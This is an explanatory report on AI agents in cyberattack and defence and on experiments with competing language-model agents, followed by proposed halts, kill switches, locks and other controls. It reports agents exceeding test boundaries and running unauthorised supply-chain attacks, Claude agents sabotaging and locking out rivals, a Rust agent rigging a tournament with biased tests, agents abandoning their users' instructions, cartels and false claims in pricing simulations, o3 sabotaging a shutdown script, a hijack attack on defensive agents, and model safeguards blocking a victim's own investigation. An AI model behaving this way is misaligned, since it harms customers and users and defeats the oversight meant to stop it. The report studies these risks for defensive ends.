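Eight months later, two OpenAI models broke into a much harder network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security and that its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

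AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no one was defending the network. The lack of defenders matters most for comparing attack with defence. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Newer models may do better, but the Zero Energy result does not show that they do. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest tier.

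Criminals do not need the best models to attack computer networks. In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen attacks increase, although more flaws were being discovered. By late November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap models and freely available hacking tools and exploited no new weaknesses, so many of their victims could have protected themselves with ordinary precautions.

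### How outsiders get hurt

Attacks can cause harm well beyond their targets. In 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, so people could not reach Reddit or Spotify. The following year North Korea used leaked US hacking tools to spread ransomware indiscriminately. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, counts these among the few attacks in more than a decade that the public widely noticed.

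AI agents have already gone past the boundaries of their tests. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests. The AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that others rely on, so it can reach everyone who installs it. (Agents that sabotage one another on a shared server come up in the next section.)

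Defences can block the people they are meant to protect. A new firewall rule may stop a company's own staff from working, and the safeguards on AI models can hinder a victim as well as a criminal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test (described earlier), Hugging Face tried to investigate with US models, but the models' safeguards blocked some of the work because it resembled hacking. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, report that the company used a Chinese model instead.

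An attacker can also take over the defender's agent. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents a proof-of-concept attack on popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack turns an agent doing defensive work against its user and runs the attacker's code. The paper does not document real victims. Defensive agents are an attractive target because they have to examine files that an attacker may have written.

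How far the damage spreads depends on what the agent can reach. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 74% of organisations said they gave agents more access than necessary. Only 22% applied access controls consistently. An agent that can open every customer's file puts every customer at risk, even if its job involves only a few of them.

### The outages of November 2026

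Patches are a less obvious source of harm. In one week of November 2026, failures at several large organisations cut off email, grounded aircraft and delayed bank payments. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations for these failures.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer |
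| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. More than 450 million people use the Microsoft service that failed (McMillan, 2026, *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*).

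The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI and agents had not caused its failure. The clearest link to AI is in the NSA outage. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an alert in October urged organisations to install fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, including those at the NSA.

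That is one official's account of one outage, which involved an internal network. No one has shown a connection between flaws found by AI and the outages that stranded passengers or delayed payments. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for. Whittaker blames decades of neglected maintenance and underinvestment. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official whom McMillan quotes, calls the aviation agency's systems "ancient" but also points to the pressure from AI.

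These explanations are compatible, since an old system is more likely to fail when someone changes it, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said its developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update.

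### When a rushed patch makes sense

An organisation can be right to install patches without testing them, even if this sometimes causes an outage. Suppose 1% of patches contain a fault that would cause a $1 million outage, and ten days of testing would catch it. Testing then saves an average of $10,000 per patch. Suppose also that a breach would cost $5 million, close to the 2024 average of $4.88 million that Choi quotes. If the daily chance of a breach through the unpatched flaw is one in 10,000, waiting ten days costs an average of about $5,000, so testing is better. If AI raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, waiting costs about $50,000, and the organisation should install the patch at once. If it installs a hundred such patches a year untested, it should expect about one outage a year.

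Including other people's losses changes the calculation. If an outage also cost customers $9 million, testing would save $100,000 per patch, and waiting would be better even at the higher risk. If a breach would expose those customers' bank details, patching quickly could again be better. An airline and a website that stores medical records should therefore follow different timetables, even for the same flaw.

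### The case for automated defence

Supporters argue that automated defence prevents far more harm than it causes. One repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of the flaw. Horne said in November that AI was allowing defenders to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had similar tools. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries to the project in June.

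The other part of the case is that people alone can no longer respond fast enough to hackers and rogue agents, a view Bomey and Sabin describe as common among executives and researchers. Some of those executives sell the tools they recommend. Nvidia, whose chips run many AI agents, has announced a platform for monitoring agents and quarantining them if necessary.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks attackers can automate more freely than defenders. An attacking agent can tell at once whether it got in, so it can keep trying until something works. Defending agents lack such a clear signal, because a day without incident may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad defensive action can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for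 it, and says that autonomous defence is not ready to be relied on.

The NCSC is building such a system, Cyber Shield, meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. It suggests judging each automated action by how far it reaches, how much damage it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can undo it.

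The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Using AI to find flaws that people then repair probably protects bystanders on balance. Attacks through old, known weaknesses are rising, which suggests that slow patching still hurts more people than hasty patching. The evidence for letting AI change live networks by itself is much weaker, and the Cyber Grand Challenge is an early warning against it. The harms are hard to compare directly because failed patches make the news, while attacks that patches prevent usually leave no trace.

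### Keeping mistakes small

Segmentation divides a network into parts with little access to one another. It works against attackers, hijacked agents and worms written to help, because it does not depend on recognising them. In 2003 the Welchia worm reached only the unclassified part of the Navy's network, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). The Marine Corps was unaffected because it had not yet fully moved to the shared network.

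Companies have too little reason to pay for such protection when others bear part of the loss. In a simple case of Choi's model, a firm that spends d on security has a 1/(1 + d) chance of a breach. If a breach would cost the firm 4, its cheapest choice is to spend 1 and accept a 50% chance. If bystanders would lose another 12, spending 3 would minimize the combined cost to the firm and bystanders, and the chance would fall to 25%. Segmentation reduces the loss from a breach. If it cut the combined loss from 16 to 4, the lowest total cost of security spending and expected damage would fall from 7 to 3. The numbers are illustrative, but liability for bystanders' losses would push firms toward more protection.

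Staged patching limits the damage from a bad fix. An organisation with 100,000 computers can install a patch on 1,000 of them, watch for trouble, and then continue. If something breaks, it rolls those machines back to the old version. Staging catches faults that appear quickly, but Microsoft's fix had already been in use since the summer when its hidden defect caused an outage. Rolling back also reopens the flaw that the patch closed, and an automated system may roll back for the wrong reason, as one machine did in DARPA's contest.

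Staging takes time that attackers can use. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing fewer systems makes it easier to follow the patching advice safely, because owners can usually spend longer testing patches for systems that outsiders can't reach directly, and rush only the patches for systems that face the internet.

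Limits on counter-attack protect people whose computers an attacker has taken over. A machine that appears to be the source of an attack may belong to a school or hospital, which would suffer more than the attacker if the victim struck back. DARPA's limit on the number of attacks was not enough, because a single attack could leave an endless loop running. Confining automated defences to their owner's network is safer, but it leaves nobody to clean up machines whose owners never patch them, which was the problem Welchia's author tried to solve. Rival armies have no common authority to enforce even this limit (see the section on military escalation).

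Disclosure schedules give software makers time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. Once an alert goes out, attackers can read it, and every organisation that uses the software has to patch at about the same time. Some outages are therefore likely to happen close together even if nothing else connects them. Telling the operators of critical systems earlier would let them test their patches first, but each extra organisation that knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely.

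The head start is also limited by how soon attackers get comparable models. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. Later tests showed a smaller gap, although the institute cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. Giving maintainers a year to fix a flaw may be too slow if an open-weight model can find the same flaw six months later.

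## Experiments with competing language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Most of what researchers know about competition between language-model agents comes from simulations, which have no real customers or users to harm. Researchers can observe what the agents fight over and how they treat each other, but usually have to infer how much a similar contest would harm outsiders.

### Sharing a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave five copies of a language model a simulated lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if every agent takes 12, the lake is empty by the third month.

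The simulation, called GovSim, also had versions about grazing sheep and polluting a river. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, while most models never did. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the number of successful runs fell from eight to five. Piatti and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their choices. Results improved when the agents had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

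Newer models still do badly when the resource is scarce. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, changed the rules so that an agent needs seven tons of fish a round and drops out for good if it can't get them. When fish were plentiful, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs across eight models. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, the overall success rate fell to 20%. Letting the agents write and vote on their own fishing laws raised the rate to 85% when fish were plentiful but only to 25% when they were scarce. Many of these models are small and cheap, and the rules differ from the original, so the results don't show how much models have improved since 2024.

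Scarcity had the same effect in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), where four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve that refills over time. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve while demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate, all three drained it, although the researchers calculated that lasting use was still possible. The agents could not communicate and were told only to keep their own supply going.

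Unequal power can also ruin a group that otherwise cooperates. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of GPT-5 sustained a shared pool of money in all five runs when they were equals, but failed in all five when one of them could move last and take everything the others had left. The older GPT-4o succeeded in all five runs under both sets of rules, so newer models are not always more restrained.

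Large groups may have more trouble cooperating than small ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for 512 simulated users, who then tended to copy whoever earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the groups did poorly. In one of the games, each contribution of 1 creates 2, which the group shares equally, so a contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

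In all these games, the agents that use up the resource also bear the loss, but real resources usually have other users. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of the sites offline, which would have shut out the programmers who rely on them.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They soon began checking for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500. An agent has little reason to send fewer requests when there is no fee, as the spam on low-fee blockchain networks showed. Anyone else who needed the system would have had almost no chance of getting a job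 through.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic also created a direct conflict by giving three copies of the same Claude model the job of rewriting one backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server. Each copy had to use a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times for each model.

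With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out of their accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Runs ended when one agent had locked out the rest, when all but one gave up, or in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop.

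| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, in some of them after an agent had first won by force |

The last figure describes only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals first, then restored their access and made peace, which would be too late for a customer who needed the service during the first hour. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may turn to force more quickly.

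The experiment can't show how often such fights happen in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog commentary, points out that the researchers chose the incompatible tasks and gave the agents full control of the server, a combination that is rare in normal use. The researchers also tested only Claude models. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't describe the case.

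### Who lost when the agents made peace

Nobody was using the backend, so the fights harmed no bystanders. If it had run a live service, customers could have found it broken or switching between versions as the agents replaced each other's work. One Mythos Preview agent considered this danger when it weighed locking out its rivals, who might be real colleagues, against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" means the live service).

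The three users whose instructions clashed would count as owners rather than bystanders, though none had chosen to enter a contest. They could still lose out when the agents settled the conflict peacefully. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and abandoned their users' instructions.

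Any outcome that left a single backend would have disappointed at least two users. The trouble with the tournament is that the agents decided without asking the users. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up the malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which is slower but leaves the decision with the users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that the system stop automatically when instructions conflict, and that agents never be able to lock one another out.

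Giving agents separate work also prevents conflicts. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because their agents avoided each other's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still completed most of their changes.

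Some jobs, such as searching for security flaws, are easy to divide among agents. When 45 Mythos Preview agents used a shared forum to look for flaws in 15 software projects, they found 266, while agents working independently found 21. The group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Agents cannot divide a single backend or a table at a popular restaurant in this way.

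### Fixing prices without being told to

Cooperation among agents can harm outsiders more than conflict does. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the standard economic model, customers buy from the cheapest seller and competition pushes the price down to about cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

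*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records a similar agreement among three agents, which held their price at 15 until the tenth and final round. One of them proposed to "avoid any unnecessary competition".

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that the test for a cartel is how sellers respond when one of them undercuts the others, because identical high prices alone don't prove that a cartel exists. Suppose three sellers pay $10 per item, and 90 customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller. If all three charge $15, each sells 30 items and earns $150 a round. A seller that drops to $14 sells all 90 and earns $360. If its rivals then cut their prices to $10, its profit disappears after that round, so with three or more rounds left, including the current one, it earns more by staying at $15. If the rivals never respond, undercutting earns more every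 round, and agents that still don't do it are probably misreading the market.

Customers pay an extra $5 whether a cartel enforces the price or it persists only through habit or error, but the remedies differ. One new seller willing to charge less could bring down an unenforced price, whereas a cartel would retaliate. Anthropic did not report what its agents did when one of them undercut the rest, so its test without a private channel does not show which kind of price they had. Competition law may not help customers when agents have no private channel either, because it is aimed at agreements between people.

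### A year of running vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, is closer to a real business. Several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and compete for customers. They can email one another, trade stock and send money. Andon Labs instructs them to run the business profitably, but neither encourages nor forbids collusion.

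In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used email to form a cartel. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) quotes the model's private remark that "my pricing coordination worked".

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, involving 13 models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. About two-thirds of those contained false claims, mostly about past payments and deliveries between the businesses. Collusion against the shared customers accounted for about a fifth, or roughly 70 emails. The researchers judged what was proposed in each email, whether or not anyone acted on it, so the study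 does not measure how much the customers overpaid.

If an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a rival, the odds that its reply would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. Li and colleagues found no sign that models earning more in the single-player version behaved worse. Misalignment rates ranged from 3.5% to 38% across models, but some of these rates are based on only a few dozen emails.

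Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but even after adjusting for that, it tried to coordinate more than twice as often. Different training might change this, as it did in the simulated market described earlier.

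Distrust between the agents can protect customers. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 deals with its rivals, which may not have harmed customers, but it also ignored customers' complaints about refunds.

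### When competition goes too far

Fierce competition can end in high prices too. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms run by the same model sold one product for 365 days, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three firms. Each model ran 15 firms across three runs. Thirteen of Gemini 3 Flash's firms and ten of GPT-5.4's went bankrupt after undercutting one another until they were selling at a loss, while none of Sonnet 4.6's went bankrupt.

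Customers paid low prices during the price war. Afterwards, the surviving firms in Gemini's markets raised their prices to about 3.4 times cost, and prices in GPT-5.4's markets reached about 3.7 times cost. Sonnet's firms settled at about 1.9 times cost, so the customers of the firms that fought hardest ended up paying the most.

Karten and colleagues then instructed some of the firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. This reduced bankruptcies when each customer saw only one firm. When customers could compare all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the instruction, because easy comparison made undercutting more tempting. A group of agents that all refuse to cut prices below a certain level is stable, but if that level gradually rises, the group becomes a cartel and customers need protection from it.

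### False claims and runaway tasks

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 field study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, used real email accounts and a private chat server instead of a simulated market. The team set up six agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides little evidence about competition. It is more useful for showing how agents affect people who never asked them for anything.

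One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept sending people replies to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Shapira and colleagues also report runaway use of computing resources and a case in which agents passed on libellous claims. The target of such claims is clearly a bystander. The researchers were looking for weaknesses rather than measuring how common they are, and they had not followed the software's security advice against letting strangers talk to an agent.

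Anthropic tested how easily agents believe one another. In each trial, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Agents can also easily ignore a true report from a single source. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one. The facts supporting the right one were split among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A person wrongly accused by several agents might therefore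 struggle to clear their name if only one agent knew the truth.

### Do similar agents act alike?

If many people rely on copies of the same model, the copies may all make the same mistake at once. Anthropic found many cases of agents behaving alike. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. Agents in several runs of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Over half of one group that was told to make something impressive built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment.

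Similarity between agents makes it hard for them to divide resources. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With randomness switched off, the pair never finished the task, because they chose the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

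Choosing at random helps less than one might expect. If N agents pick independently from K targets and all follow the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Two agents with eight targets can choose different ones up to 87.5% of the time, but five agents with ten targets can do so only 30% of the time. Yuan and colleagues improved coordination by having each agent divide up the whole task and then take the part that matched its public label, such as leader or follower. Because the agents reasoned alike, they usually arrived at the same division, and success on the researchers' tests rose to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict one another. The agents in these tests shared a goal, however, whereas two shopping assistants with different owners might agree on the division but both want the better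 half.

Some evidence from finance seems to point the other way. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), presented at a June 2026 conference co-hosted by the Bank of Finland, describes an experiment on herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow the market. The experiment repeated a 2009 study of human finance professionals with 32 AI traders, whose decisions averaged the answers of four models. The asset would be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time.

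In the version of the game where following the crowd could be profitable, the professionals did so in about 6% of their decisions and the AI traders never did. The AI traders bought on good hints and sold on bad ones 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. On this evidence, AI traders might make bubbles and panics less likely.

The AI traders avoided herding partly by mistake. In one example, the earlier trades were mostly purchases, so the asset was probably worth about 83 even to a trader with an unfavourable hint. Claude 3.7 ignored those trades, valued the asset at 30 and planned to sell at 62. The models herded in 47% of cases when Hansen and Lee guided them towards the most profitable decisions. That version of the experiment may be a better guide to real markets, since a trading firm would want its agents to maximise profit. The models tested are also old, and newer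 ones may take account of earlier trades without help.

Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy each other, while Anthropic's examples involve agents that make the same choice independently. If 100 identical traders each follow a separate hint that is right 70% of the time, about 70 will usually be right and 30 wrong, and they can trade with one another. If all 100 follow the same hint, they will all be on the same side, and 30% of the time they will all be wrong.

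Copies of a model can also share unusual errors. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the AI traders bought on bad news and sold on good news in 25% of their decisions, but they never did so with the usual colours. A firm that tested one agent with the usual colours would have missed the problem, and every customer using the same model would have had it.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to be more varied, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But different histories help only if they lead to different decisions. Trading agents that read the same news and watch the same prices are more like the traders with a single hint. The 400 simulated agents described earlier nearly doubled the depth of a crash without having to copy one another, because they shared a model that sold when prices fell.

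## Protocols and stop mechanisms for AI agents, 2021 to 2026

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) whether financial markets need new controls that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Three months earlier, the Bank had told Parliament that its supervisors had already taken steps to keep existing regulation flexible and effective. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible shift towards rules written specifically for AI.

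Engineers, economists and lawyers have proposed many other protections, most of which nobody has tried on competing agents. To compare them, suppose two outside firms look after the server that runs a clinic's online booking system. The software supplier's agent has orders to install a new version, while the maintenance contractor's agent has orders to keep the old version running and restore it if anything changes. Both agents work as intended, and neither has any information about the other.

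Each change takes bookings offline for two minutes, and one minute after it finishes, the other agent starts to undo it. In an hour the agents make 20 changes, so patients can't book for 40 of those 60 minutes. The patients are bystanders because they don't own an agent and didn't choose either firm.

### Halts triggered by activity

A circuit breaker for a server could count reversals, meaning changes that restore an earlier version, much as a stock market's circuit breaker tracks prices. A monitor that neither agent controls would log every change and mark the reversals. At the third reversal within an hour, it would block that change, freeze the server's software and alert the clinic. In the example, the freeze comes nine minutes after the first change, when bookings have been offline for a total of six minutes.

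Wikipedia has long had a rule like this for people. An editor who reverses others' work on a page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block. But Geiger and Halfaker found that most reversals between Wikipedia's bots were routine maintenance, so a simple limit on reversals would also stop useful work.

A financial market could compare how much agents trade with how much they keep. In the worst 14 seconds of the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. A halt based on that ratio might have come sooner than one based on price. But high-frequency traders hold little on ordinary days too, so the limit would need to be tested against normal trading.

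Agents can also trigger a halt on purpose. The freeze in the example leaves the new version in place, as the supplier wants, so a supplier's agent that knew the rule could reinstall that version twice to have the halt protect it. If the rule restored the old version instead, the contractor's agent would gain from provoking a halt. An outsider could also provoke one to keep the clinic from installing a security fix. The clinic could suspend whoever causes needless halts, but only if it knows whose agent caused them.

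### Kill switches

To switch off an agent, someone has to cancel its login details, end its running programs, withdraw its pending actions, and restore whatever it was using to working order. Without the last step, an agent stopped halfway through an installation would leave the clinic with no booking system.

If the clinic's staff take 15 minutes to find and stop the supplier's agent, bookings will have been down for ten minutes. They will be down for two more while the contractor's agent restores the old version. This ends the conflict, but the old version stays in place only because the staff found the supplier's agent first.

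EU rules have required a version of this control in finance since 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, which Knight Capital could not do in 2012. Popowicz (2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*) reported in September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, wanted such a switch for AI before regulation arrived.

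An agent must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that shuts it down. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, but the precaution is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

Payment companies could restrict agents whose owners do nothing to stop them. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests cutting agents off from networks such as Visa and Stripe. It argues that enforcement need not be perfect, because an agent without access to money can't do much on a large scale. This would hinder a shopping or trading agent, but not the two agents on the clinic's server, which don't buy anything.

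### Rate limits and a spare system

A common kind of rate limit gives each agent an allowance that refills over time. If the allowance holds up to b actions and refills at r actions an hour, the agent can take at most

b + rt

actions in t hours. An allowance of ten that refills at 60 an hour permits 70 requests in the first hour. An agent that checks for an opening 30 times a second would otherwise send 108,000.

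If each agent on the clinic's server can make only one change an hour, bookings are offline for four minutes an hour instead of 40. The limit also gives people time to notice, because a feedback loop that needs twenty rounds to do serious damage takes most of a day. But the agents will go on fighting until someone steps in. If an installation goes wrong, the agent that made it has to wait an hour to repair it. The limit applies to each agent separately, so ten agents could still take bookings offline for 20 minutes an hour.

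The clinic could also protect patients by keeping a copy of its diary on a separate machine and taking bookings there whenever the main system fails. It would then matter less which agent wins. Breeden raised a similar idea for banks hit by cyberattacks. One bank might take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022, or each might keep a completely separate backup. A backup costs money, however, and it fails too if the agents can reach it.

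### Handing the dispute to a person

Breeden thinks a person probably can't realistically check everything an agent does. Disputes are rarer than actions, so a person might check only the disputes. The system would freeze the disputed resource, collect each agent's instructions and recent actions, and send them to someone with authority over the resource. On the clinic's server, that person is the clinic's manager, because each firm can give orders only to its own agent. If the dispute starts at two in the morning, the manager may not answer until seven, but until then patients can book on whichever version the freeze left running.

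A freeze does much more harm in a fast market, where people may urgently need to sell, and it may be impossible between armed drones.

Reviewers can also fall behind suddenly. Suppose a reviewer can settle six disputes an hour and *a* disputes arrive each hour. In a standard queueing model, the average dispute then takes 1/(6 − *a*) hours to settle, including the wait. That average rises from one hour when five disputes arrive per hour to ten hours when 5.9 do. An agent that gains from delay could therefore raise false disputes to fill the queue.

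Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. Among firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Agents had "conditional autonomy" at 22% of firms and broad autonomy at only 2%.

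### Locks and ownership records

Programmers have long used locks to stop two programs from changing the same thing at once. For example, an agent might ask a lock service for a lock on a server and receive it for ten minutes, along with the number 41. If the agent stalls, the lock expires and the next agent gets number 42. The server then refuses any change marked 41, so the first agent can't overwrite newer work if it resumes after its lock has expired. In 2006, Google's engineers described Chubby, a lock service with this kind of protection.

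A lock would stop the clinic's agents from interrupting each other during an installation, but it would not settle which version the clinic should run. When the supplier's agent released the lock, the contractor's agent could take it and restore the old version. An ownership record addresses this by naming the person who decides. If the record shows that the clinic's manager chooses the version, the server can refuse both agents until the manager approves a version.

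These tools work only if agents can't remove them. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had full control of their server and used that control to lock each other out, so the lock service has to run somewhere agents can't change it.

### Declaring goals in advance

Requiring the agents to declare their plans first would prevent a fight over the clinic's server. The supplier's agent would register its owner, the server, the new version and a time. The contractor's agent would register its order to keep the old version. The service would detect that the entries conflict and ask the manager before either agent made a change. Of all the measures, this one helps patients most because they lose no time.

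Airliners use a simple channel of this kind. When two planes are about to collide, their onboard systems exchange signals so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their onboard system was telling them to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, but the other plane was also descending, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board. Where a person can overrule such a system, everyone needs to know beforehand which instruction takes priority.

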